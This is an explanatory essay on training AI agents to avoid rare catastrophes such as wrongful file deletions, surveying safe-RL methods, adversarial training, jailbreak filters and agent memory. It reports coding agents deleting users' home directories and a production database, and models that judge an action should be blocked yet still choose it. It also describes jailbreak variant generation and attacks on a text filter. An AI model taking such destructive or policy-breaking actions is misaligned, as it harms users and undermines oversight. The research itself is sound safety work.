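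Suppose a designer allows one wrongful deletion per 100,000 jobs, each deletion counts as 1, and each batch contains 1,000 jobs. A batch with one wrongful deletion averages 0.001 per job, which is 0.00099 above the limit. A clean batch is 0.00001 below it. After an accident, λ rises by 0.00099η and then falls by 0.00001η per clean batch, so 99 clean batches return it to where it started. Those 100 batches contain one accident in 100,000 jobs, which is exactly what the designer allowed. But a long safe stretch removes the added penalty even if that penalty was the only reason the agent was safe.

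With a limit of zero, λ would never fall. It would rise with every cost, including unavoidable ones, until the agent avoided any action with an estimated risk. Even a permanently high λ doesn't preserve what the agent learned about which actions are dangerous, because λ is a single number for all situations and sets only how strongly the agent avoids cost. The network that predicts costs stores that information, and it can forget just as an ordinary value network can.

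The multiplier λ is also hard to control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is often too high by the time the cost comes down. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings with a PID controller, which also adjusts λ according to the size of the current violation and whether the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes the ordinary and PID versions as special cases. These controllers react faster to costs that occur regularly, but they can't react to an accident that isn't in the batch.

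Some researchers use a network to set a different multiplier for each situation, which would let the agent be stricter near junctions than elsewhere. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network can overgeneralize and penalize safe places close to a hazard, and it makes the oscillation worse. The paper proposes a more stable way to train the network.

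### Measuring the worst outcomes

A limit on average cost allows rare disasters if the cost of the other episodes is low enough. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

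Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the cost of those bad episodes directly. To estimate it, we sort the episodes by cost and average the costs of the worst fraction α. In the example, the CVaR for the worst 10% is 100. An agent can minimize CVaR or use a multiplier to keep it below a limit.

*Saute RL* (2022) compares several methods on a simulated car that has to reach goals. The methods earned similar returns, between 2.7 and 3.0, but had very different costs during training:

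| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR with a multiplier | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier had a lower average cost than the ordinary one but a higher 99th percentile. The CVaR method had no cost in at least 90% of episodes, yet its 99th percentile was 39. Sauté, which adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state, had a 99th percentile of zero but a mean of 0.22. All of its cost therefore came from at most 1% of episodes, which must have averaged at least 22 each.

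CVaR works well when a batch contains several examples of the bad outcome. If a catastrophe happens once in 100,000 episodes, the chance that a batch of 1,000 contains none is

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

In 99% of batches, the worst episodes are all ordinary ones, and the agent learns to avoid those. Suppose ordinary episodes have almost no cost and a catastrophe has a cost of 50,000. The true CVaR for the worst 1% is 50, but the estimate is close to zero in 99 batches out of 100 and about 5,000 in the other.

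Averaging over the worst 1% of episodes also multiplies the catastrophe's contribution by only 100, compared with an ordinary average. A narrower tail would increase this factor but leave fewer episodes to learn from. The CVaR equals the full 50,000 only if the tail's share of episodes is no larger than the catastrophe's probability, 1 in 100,000, and a batch then needs 100,000 episodes to supply a single example.

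### When agents can control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether standard methods keep the worst episodes within the cost limit. They used simulated robots that either navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit. In both settings, the robot accumulates cost during steps in which it breaks a rule. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if the ten worst episodes had an average cost of 25 or less.

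Five standard algorithms all failed on the navigation tasks, with tail costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot must reach a series of goals, three algorithms earned returns of about 25, but even their average costs exceeded the limit. A fourth, CPO, brought its average cost down to 19, but its return fell to 2.9 and its tail cost was still 139.

A further 38 training runs tested four stricter approaches, including giving the agent its remaining budget, updating the multiplier from the worst recent episodes, and predicting the whole distribution of future costs. As the constraints tightened, the robots stopped reaching their goals, but the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. An agent can therefore give up its task and still be unsafe. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations continued through much of the episode, so a robot that moves into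 a hazard and stays there could accumulate hundreds of units of cost without achieving anything.

The speed-limit tasks were much easier. OQ-SAC, which predicts the distribution of future costs and penalizes its upper quarter, was tail-safe in every run on three of the four tasks and in four of five runs on the last. Simplified versions were also safe on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested them. So was an ordinary multiplier trained with a stricter limit of 5 or 10, though they ran this only once per setting. They conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. This is a correlation across eight tasks, and all the successes were on speed-limit tasks, so something else about the navigation tasks might explain the difference.

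To look at this within one task, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The agent with two hazards stayed within the limit most often, so ranking by the number of safe episodes would have placed it above the agent with one hazard, even though its tail cost was nearly three times as high.

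By this criterion, safe deletion should be learnable, because an agent can clear an old mirror completely without following a junction. But the training methods in this study would still need the failure to occur often enough to be measured.

### Penalizing disagreement between cost predictions

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) try to make an agent careful in situations it has rarely met. They train five cost critics, networks that each predict how much cost will follow an action. The critics start from different random parameters and train on different random selections of the data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the agent treats that difference as an additional cost.

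The size of this penalty comes from a formula that Louis Bachelier devised in 1900 for pricing options. With the default settings, it reduces to multiplying the standard deviation σ of the five predictions by about 0.002. The score that training uses for each action is then

norm(A_R) − λ · norm(A_C + 0.002σ)

where A_R and A_C estimate how much more reward and cost the action brings than usual, and "norm" rescales a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaling limits how much severity can matter. In a batch of 1,024 steps, a single step's normalized cost can't exceed 32, however much harm it did.

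Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, with five training runs each, or 175 runs in total. They replaced the usual costs with a small charge for large movements and an occasional spike of 5 or 10 units. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any task. On Push1, where a robot pushes a box, BCPPO was better on both measures than every alternative. The four-legged Ant robot gives a less favourable picture:

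| Method | Push1 return | Push1 tail cost | Ant return | Ant tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1,287 | 0.16 |
| CVaR-weighted training | 0.19 | 0.28 | 910 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 0.41 | 1.33 | 3,943 | 0.54 |

The limits were 0.65 per step on Push1 and 3.4 on Ant. On Ant, the ordinary multiplier method stayed far below the limit and earned three times BCPPO's return, so BCPPO gave up a lot of reward to avoid costs the designer had allowed. The tail estimates are also rough because each comes from the single worst of 20 test episodes.

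The disagreement penalty probably didn't cause that caution either. λ multiplies the whole cost term, so the penalty disappears when λ is zero, and λ was above zero in only 0.1% of logged updates on Ant. When Hou and colleagues repeated single updates with and without the penalty, the resulting parameters were identical in four saved models with λ = 0. A long stretch below the cost limit can therefore remove the penalty for unfamiliar situations along with the penalty for cost.

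They also tested whether disagreement indicates missing experience by removing one region of the data and retraining the critics. Disagreement identified that region better than when they removed the same amount of data elsewhere. If λ is positive, the method can therefore respond to an unfamiliar situation before any failure occurs. But an unfamiliar folder may be harmless, and all five critics may confidently predict no cost for a dangerous folder that looks ordinary.

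### Switching between reward and recovery

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, replace the multiplier with a switch. After each batch, the algorithm compares the costs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. If they are close enough, the next update increases reward. If not, it reduces cost and ignores reward. The comparison works as follows:

1. The algorithm divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1.
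2. It checks whether too few episodes have zero cost and whether too many are at the cap.
3. It compares the costs in between with a smooth reference curve. The measure it uses, the kernelized Stein discrepancy, doesn't require an estimate of the agent's own cost distribution.
4. It adds the weighted differences to the risk of the reference distribution itself and selects recovery if the total is above a threshold.

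The cap removes differences in severity between violations. With a limit of 25, for example, costs of 26 and 50,000 both become 1. Chemingui and colleagues intend this because they treat every violation as equally catastrophic.

Each method was trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds. The table shows the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, and the average return in those episodes. CarGoal1 is a version of PointGoal1 with a car.

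| Method | PointGoal1 within limit | PointGoal1 return | CarGoal1 within limit | CarGoal1 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 | 25.7% | 22.9 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 | 99.7% | 3.2 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 | 99.8% | 12.7 |

SteinGate matched the safety of EVO, which fits a statistical model to extreme costs, and earned about three or four times the return. This suggests that extreme costs in navigation tasks may be more controllable than Tetteh and Fleming found, perhaps because Tetteh and Fleming's agents trained for only a million steps, but the two studies measured different things. About 26 episodes in the last fifth of each PointGoal1 run still exceeded the limit, and the percentage of episodes over the limit doesn't show by how much they exceeded it.

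On these tasks, the algorithm bases each decision to switch modes on only 16 episodes. Chemingui and colleagues write that an isolated high-cost episode is averaged with the others and doesn't immediately change the mode, but their default settings seem to imply a stricter switch. The settings appear to count an episode as risky once its cost reaches about half the limit. Under the default reference curve, 11% of episodes would do so, which already exceeds the 10% threshold, and any difference from the reference adds to that. The algorithm could then choose reward only through a separate rule, which relies on the observed costs when practically no episode has reached the limit. On this reading, one violation is enough to trigger recovery, but the next batch without a violation can end it.

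### What a single failure can change

The usual benchmarks supply far more cost data than a real catastrophe would. The better PointGoal1 agents typically have an average cost of about 48 per 1,000-step episode. At that rate, an agent would accumulate about 48,000 units of cost over a million steps. The costs are also graded: an episode with 20 violations is slightly better than one with 30, so the agent can tell whether a small change to its policy helped. A catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 episodes has a 1% chance of appearing in the same million steps, and the agent sees no milder version of it beforehand.

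One failure can raise a multiplier, dominate a CVaR estimate or switch SteinGate to recovery. But these effects mostly last for a few updates, and they make the agent avoid whatever its cost estimates identify as the cause of the failure, which may be wrong after one example. An agent trained with any of these methods probably would not have learned the right lesson from the September accident alone.

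A designer who knows the cause could give the agent a cost that occurs more often. For example, each script that empties a folder without first checking whether it is a link could add 1 unit of cost, whether or not it destroys anything. Liu and Feng similarly recommend including near misses as well as crashes in the training data. The agent would incur this cost in many harmless jobs, and could avoid it by adding the check instead of refusing to delete. If the multiplier later fell and the agent began to skip the check, most lapses would do no damage but would still raise the cost. However, this protects only against the cause the designer identified.

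Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further and move safety out of the learned part of the system. Their car learns what to aim for, such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which vehicles to let through. A conventional planner then looks for a path that fits these aims without leaving the road or coming too close to another vehicle's predicted path. They used proprietary software to demonstrate this on merging traffic and didn't compare it with other methods.

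The program that runs a coding agent's scripts could resolve every link before a deletion and so enforce the rule against deleting anything outside the named folder. This check would still let the agent delete an old mirror, and later training could not remove it. It would not help with a harm that nobody had anticipated, and it would fail if the agent named the wrong folder.

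## Turning one failure into many training examples

Most of the methods so far need more examples of failure than one real catastrophe can supply. A developer can create more in simulation, where deleting a project harms nobody. But the new failures have to differ from the first one in useful ways. A thousand copies of the September mirror with new folder names would probably teach an agent little about mistaking a home directory for a backup.

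### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a learning problem in which one catastrophe outside training counts as complete failure. The agent acts over a series of episodes, each producing a transcript (the record of its observations and actions) and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript to an oracle that judges whether it is catastrophic. During a real episode, there is no time to consult the oracle. The aim is to earn about as much reward as the best policy that never acts catastrophically.

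The oracle can judge invented transcripts too, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. It should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could plausibly meet. If the oracle judged by the outcome alone, such as whether files had vanished, no policy could always avoid that label, because disks sometimes fail on their own.

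With unlimited access to the oracle, a simple loop solves the problem:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, let the agent act in a real episode.

If the agent is a competent learner, the loop eventually stops finding catastrophes, because each catastrophe becomes a new training example and such an agent needs only a limited number of them. Step 1 is difficult because there can be too many sequences of observations to try. An environment that can present either of two observations at each of 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ possible sequences.

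A practical version replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second program that learns to construct situations in which the agent fails. The adversary earns +1 for each catastrophe and −1 for each unsuccessful attempt. The agent trains on every catastrophe and acts for real only after surviving N attempts in a row. This form of adversarial training makes rare failures common in the training data, so they no longer need a large weight to influence the agent.

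Christiano saw serious problems with adversarial training and did not expect it to work alone. N clean attempts are evidence only about the situations that the adversary can construct. The oracle can also fail, because a powerful agent's action could be catastrophic and still look harmless to a human judge. He thought the judge would have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent. Deletions are easier to judge, since a program can compare a simulated disk before and after.

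### Making rare events common in simulation

If the designer already knows which event is dangerous, no adversary is necessary. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events that happen by chance whatever the agent does, such as a broken cable in a computer network. Their simulator raises the probability of the event from its true value ε to a higher value ε̂. The algorithm then multiplies each result by a likelihood ratio, the true probability of what happened divided by its simulated probability:

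- w = ε / ε̂ if the rare event happens
- w = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) if it doesn't

Suppose that one cleanup job in 100,000 involves a folder with junctions, that the agent always follows them, and that each accident carries a penalty of 100,000. The true average penalty is 1 per job. If half the simulated jobs contain junctions, each accident has a weight of 0.00002, so its penalty counts as 0.00002 × 100,000 = 2. Half the jobs then have a penalty of 2 and the rest have none, so the average is still 1.

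| | Natural rate | Junctions in half the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an accident | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Weighted cost of an accident | 100,000 | 2 |
| Jobs for a standard error of 0.1 | 10 million | 100 |

This solves the noise problem from the previous section. The agent gets many small penalties instead of one enormous one, so gradient clipping cuts much less. But the correction keeps the average penalty the same, so the penalty function still has to reflect the failure's severity.

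Frank and colleagues' algorithm also adjusts ε̂ as it learns, so that the rare event's share of the simulation roughly matches its share of the total expected reward or penalty. If junction accidents and routine errors each carry an average penalty of 1 unit per job, about half the simulated jobs should contain junctions. How often the agent meets an event in simulation therefore depends on the event's severity as well as its natural frequency, whereas prioritized replay favours surprising events.

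They tested this on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm settled on a failure every 54 days, 27 times as often, and estimated the network's long-term value much faster than ordinary learning did. It evaluated a fixed policy without improving it. *FIRE* (2022) extends the approach to learning a policy for an agent that decides where to run online services and where to keep backups. If servers fail only at their natural rate in training, the agent may learn that backups aren't worth their storage cost.

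The correction becomes less reliable when a failure takes many unusual steps, because the ratios multiply. If a simulator makes each of 20 steps twice as likely as in reality, the sequence has a weight of about one millionth. A few sequences with much larger weights can then dominate the estimate. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which deals with delays in queues, describes a way to reduce the resulting variance by weighting states instead of whole sequences. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), Corso, Kim and colleagues train a network to choose the simulated probabilities at each step.

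The largest demonstration comes from vehicle testing. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the cars around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres at the worst moments. They discarded every training step in which no crash was near, which removed 99.3% of the steps in one experiment. When they kept those steps, the surrounding cars never learned to cause crashes.

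In ordinary simulated traffic, the self-driving car crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million tests of 400 metres each. In the trained traffic, it crashed 3.2 times per thousand tests. After correction, both gave the same crash rate within the margin of error, but reaching the chosen precision took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic. Those figures imply that it took about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic and 290 in the trained traffic, presumably because the weights of the crashes in the trained traffic were so unequal.

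If the trained traffic had produced only some of the possible kinds of crash, the corrected rate would probably have been too low, and one variant of the method did underestimate it. Feng and colleagues checked the final version against 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the types and severities of crashes matched. This match is unusually good evidence that artificial failures cover the real ones. To repeat the check for a coding agent, a developer would need an equally realistic model of how people arrange their disks. Feng and colleagues used the crashes only to test the car and left training on such events to future work.

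### Searching for failures with weaker agents

A designer may not know which situations are dangerous, and a good agent fails too rarely to reveal them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it was worse. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To find where the finished agent fails, the tester generates many situations, runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

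They tried this on a simulated racing car and on a humanoid body that had to stay standing. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents in each setting.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Situations that caused failures in training | None found | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

The middle row shows the risk of relying on past accidents to test an agent. The agent can pass such a test while the underlying weakness remains. Repeating old failures usually worked better than random testing on the humanoid, but one of the five humanoid agents handled all of those situations and still fell in others. None of the old failures recurred in driving either, although there were fewer than 20 to try.

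Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate the overall failure rate. They sampled situations in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk, so a situation with 100 times the risk was sampled ten times as often. They then weighted the results by likelihood ratios to correct for the uneven sampling. On the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000, more than the agent's entire training.

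The search depends on weaker agents failing in related ways. An older coding model might follow junctions more often than a new one, and running it on thousands of simulated disks could show which layouts are risky. But it might never get far enough to make some of the newer model's mistakes. In the September accident, the agent found that the existing script would not work and wrote its own. A weaker agent might have stopped before writing a new script.

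*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of search to direct training. The method stores situations the agent has visited and regularly measures how well the agent does from each. Training episodes then start more often in situations where the agent's success rate is far below the best recorded for similar ones. This comparison keeps the agent from spending much time on situations where a crash is already unavoidable.

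On a simulated racetrack, their agent reached the goal 74% of the time, compared with 50% for DQN and 65% for an older method that restarts from stored situations without measuring safety. The agent still failed about a quarter of the time, so its failures were far from rare. But the technique would suit coding agents, because a developer can save a copy of a disk just before a bad decision and start as many attempts from it as needed.

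### Attacking a text filter

People can also do the searching. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried to make a language model continue stories without ever injuring a character, as a harmless substitute for a real catastrophe. A classifier read each proposed sentence and rejected it if the estimated probability of an injury was too high. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

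1. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier missed, which added 1,492 training examples. Labellers judged 46% of these to be injuries.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the contractors' examples, and people checked the labels. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

| | Before | After all three rounds |
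|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Each round, including the paraphrases, made failures harder to find, and the failures that contractors did find became milder. But the third row shows no measurable gain on ordinary text, where two misses are too few to reveal even a large improvement. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said that the gains were mainly against the kinds of attack used in training.

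The failures found also depended on who was searching. Contractors attacking the final classifier mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. The contractors' growing difficulty in finding failures was therefore a poor guide to how many serious ones remained.

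Ziegler and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at about 0.18%, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless text. By Elkan's formula, that threshold is appropriate if a missed injury is about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. The false alarms did almost no harm, since the story generator could try another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A coding agent that refused a quarter of harmless deletions would be much more annoying to use.

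### Writing variants of a few examples

Ziegler and colleagues started from nearly 700 human-written failures. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from as few as one of each kind. They worked on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Their defence is a filter that reads each prompt before the model does, and it learns from new jailbreaks as follows:

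1. The developer identifies a successful jailbreak.
2. Another language model summarises its strategy and writes up to 1,000 prompts in the same style, each aimed at a different harmful request.
3. The filter trains on the original, the variants and a collection of harmless prompts.

With one observed example of each of six attack strategies, the best filter cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6%. It cut the rate by 93.6% for altered versions of the strategies that were not in its training data. The average success rate over both sets was 1.3%. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples instead of varied ones, with the same amount of data, the rate was 12%, about nine times as high.

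Peng and colleagues tested a simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the jailbreaks and their variants. The rules also worked well on further examples of the same strategies, but they were too narrow and lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. The altered versions are a better test than new prompts in the old style, but they still use the six original strategies, so they don't show whether a defence would work against a seventh.

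The best filter refused few additional harmless prompts, which is encouraging but not a test of overgeneralization. The harmless prompts were ordinary conversations, and some from the same collection were in the training data. Harmless near-matches would have been more informative, such as a question about how jailbreaks work. For deletions, the developer could pair each dangerous variant with a safe twin:

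| Dangerous variant | Harmless near-match |
|---|---|
| An old mirror with junctions to the live project | An old mirror with no links |
| A "temporary" path that leads to the home directory | A real temporary folder |
| A backup that is the only copy | A backup with a verified duplicate |

In every row, the agent should check what the folder is before deciding. If the training set contained only the left column, an agent could fit it perfectly by refusing every deletion.

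Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single output can cause great harm, because the defence starts only after somebody has noticed an attack. The same is true of accidents, since writing variants of the September deletion could protect later developers but not the one already affected.

### How OpenAI trains coding agents against destructive actions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's own edits. To train against data loss, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also instructed the agent to ask the user about conflicts before continuing.

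OpenAI then built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces the results, lists scores of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, where 1 is best. The last gain was larger than those of the previous three releases combined, so the training probably helped, though the models also differ in other ways. If the score is a pass rate, the newest of these models still failed about one test in eight. A single score also can't show whether the model became less likely to undo edits that the user wanted undone.

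In July 2026, users reported serious deletions by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes an executive who lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup, and a developer who lost a production database when the agent ran destructive tests nobody had requested. In all the reported cases, the agent had full access to the machine and ran without a sandbox, which is a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change.

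OpenAI attributed the file deletions to a mistake with HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home directory. The model tried to point HOME at a temporary folder for its own use, and then deleted the real home directory. The accident involved no conflicting edit, so it was outside the situations that OpenAI had described simulating for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company responded by telling the agent not to reuse such settings, strengthening automatic checks on risky deletions and adding more reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.

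Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rates were low. A low rate can still produce many accidents when a model does a very large number of tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio alone doesn't show how many flags there were, and a fall from 2,000 to 1,000 would be much stronger evidence than a fall from 20 to 10. The flags also cover more than data loss. OpenAI changed both the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, so the result can't show how much any one kind of training example contributed. The company adds that models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and that an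 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI tests more directly whether Astra's resistance to jailbreaks extends beyond its training examples. It trains Astra on adversarial prompts from automated attackers, but half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker it kept out of training. Astra refused most of the prompts in those tests. A developer could test for destructive actions the same way by keeping a whole type of accident out of training. For example, the agent might train on conflicting edits and misdirected settings, then first encounter a mirror full of junctions in the test.

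## Storing the lesson in notes, adapters or weights

The training methods described so far usually improve the next version of a model. A developer whose agent has just deleted a project may not want to wait for the next version, and often can't retrain the model. The developer can instead put the lesson in a note that the agent reads before acting, train an adapter (a small set of added parameters that the agent can load or remove), or edit a few of the model's existing parameters.

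Agents often benefit from their own corrections within a session. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors in which an agent recovered from one error and then made another during the same task. The agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when they were the same type as the first, and from 47.5% when they were a different type. The first error and its fix were still in the context window, the text a model can read at one time. A new session starts without them, so someone has to supply the lesson again.

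### Writing the lesson down

Reflexion, a 2023 method, has an agent explain each failure in a short note and adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with these notes solved 91% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without them. In that test the agent retries the same problem, so a note only has to fit one task. A note helps with later tasks only if the agent identifies the real cause and describes it correctly, the system keeps the note and retrieves it at the right moment, and the agent then acts on it.

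Agents often misidentify the cause of a failure. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks they had already failed three times and let them learn only from further failures. Some agents kept notes, while others adjusted their harness, the program that manages a model's prompts and tools. The researchers checked the stored lessons by hand. The table shows how often each kind of error appeared in lessons from simulated household tasks. A lesson could contain more than one kind.

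| Error in the lesson | Qwen3.5-27B, notes | Qwen3.5-27B, harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a harmful step as good practice | 41.3% | 29.9% | 21.2% |
| Blames the wrong cause | 46.5% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Drops a condition or overstates certainty | 32.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| Gives advice likely to cause new failures | 35.5% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

In one case, an agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". After the September accident, an agent could similarly turn "check for links before deleting a folder" into "never delete a folder". These error rates are probably higher than they would be after an obvious accident, because nobody told the agents they had failed, whereas the agent that deleted the project detected the damage immediately.

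When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had verified, agents in all five setups solved somewhat more of the original tasks. But on new tasks, agents in four of the five setups did no better than agents with no lessons, because the lessons were tied to particular steps of the original task. Learning from successful attempts improved performance on new tasks much more, so a developer should probably store a correct mirror rebuild alongside the account of the failed one.

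An agent can also keep a wrong diagnosis after the evidence contradicts it. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes Reflexion agents that store a confident but false account of a task and keep acting on it in later attempts. The more often an agent repeated the same reflection, the more attempts it tended to need to succeed, with a correlation of 0.81. Hard tasks could cause both, but in some environments the agents did better when the researchers removed the memory. The survey suggests making an agent cite specific past events for every lesson it writes, which would at least catch lessons without evidence.

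### Keeping notes and finding them again

Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a faulty rule influences what the agent does, and that the agent then derives new rules from the record of what it did. The error can come back in a new rule after the old one has gone. Their alternative keeps only the records of past attempts and their outcomes. For each task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or writes fresh guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. The table compares this with storing the guidance for reuse:

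| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is a reason to keep the full log of a catastrophe alongside any summary the agent writes, because a later and better model could learn a different lesson from the log.

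Too many notes are also harmful. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could add lessons to its "playbook" but never revise or remove them. On a financial labelling task, its accuracy peaked at 57.0% after 150 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the playbook had 919 entries, about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 6.9%. By then, 72% of the agent's responses contained no final answer that the test could read.

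The same research gives the clearest measurement of how often failures recur while an agent is adapting. In a run of 500 financial-reasoning tasks, the agent made 142 failures that Nguyen and colleagues confirmed against the correct answers. They converted each failure's description and diagnosis into an embedding and counted two failures as related if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8. Of the 142 failures, 115 (81%) had at least one related failure later in the run, and 17 had twenty or more. All the tasks came from one field, so some of the matches may describe different mistakes in similar words. There was also no comparison with an agent that kept no lessons, so we can't tell whether the lessons reduced recurrence. But writing a lesson after each failure was far from enough to stop related failures.

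The improved system can revise, merge and delete entries, and consults earlier failures that an external check has confirmed. It raised accuracy on the financial-reasoning tasks from 70.0% to 80.5%. But it also periodically removes entries that have never been rated for usefulness, which could easily include a warning about a rare catastrophe.

Other systems rank notes in ways that would work against such a warning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, run each training task with and without the retrieved notes and compare both the success rate and the quality of the attempts, including how many steps they took. The difference updates a usefulness score u for each note. For a new task, the system ranks the notes by

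α · similarity + (1 − α) · (u + bonus)

where α sets the balance and the bonus favours notes that the system has rarely tried. With one model, this raised average success on household, shopping and science tasks from 58.2% to 85.3%, so notes can clearly help with ordinary work.

The score doesn't account for severity. Suppose a note tells the agent to check for links before deleting anything, and one job in 100,000 contains a dangerous link. In nearly every comparison, the agent succeeds with or without the note, but the note adds a step. The note's measured usefulness therefore drifts slightly below zero, however much harm it would prevent. A developer could avoid this by recording each note's severity, including it in the ranking and exempting notes with the highest severity from deletion.

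### When the agent knows better and acts anyway

An agent may retrieve the right lesson, recognise that an action is unsafe, and still choose it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested three open-weight models in a simulated workspace. In each scenario, one available action would work but broke a stated policy. The researchers asked the model to judge that action, and separately measured how probable the model made it compared with the alternatives. The table shows how often a model correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it:

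| Model | Scenarios out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 |

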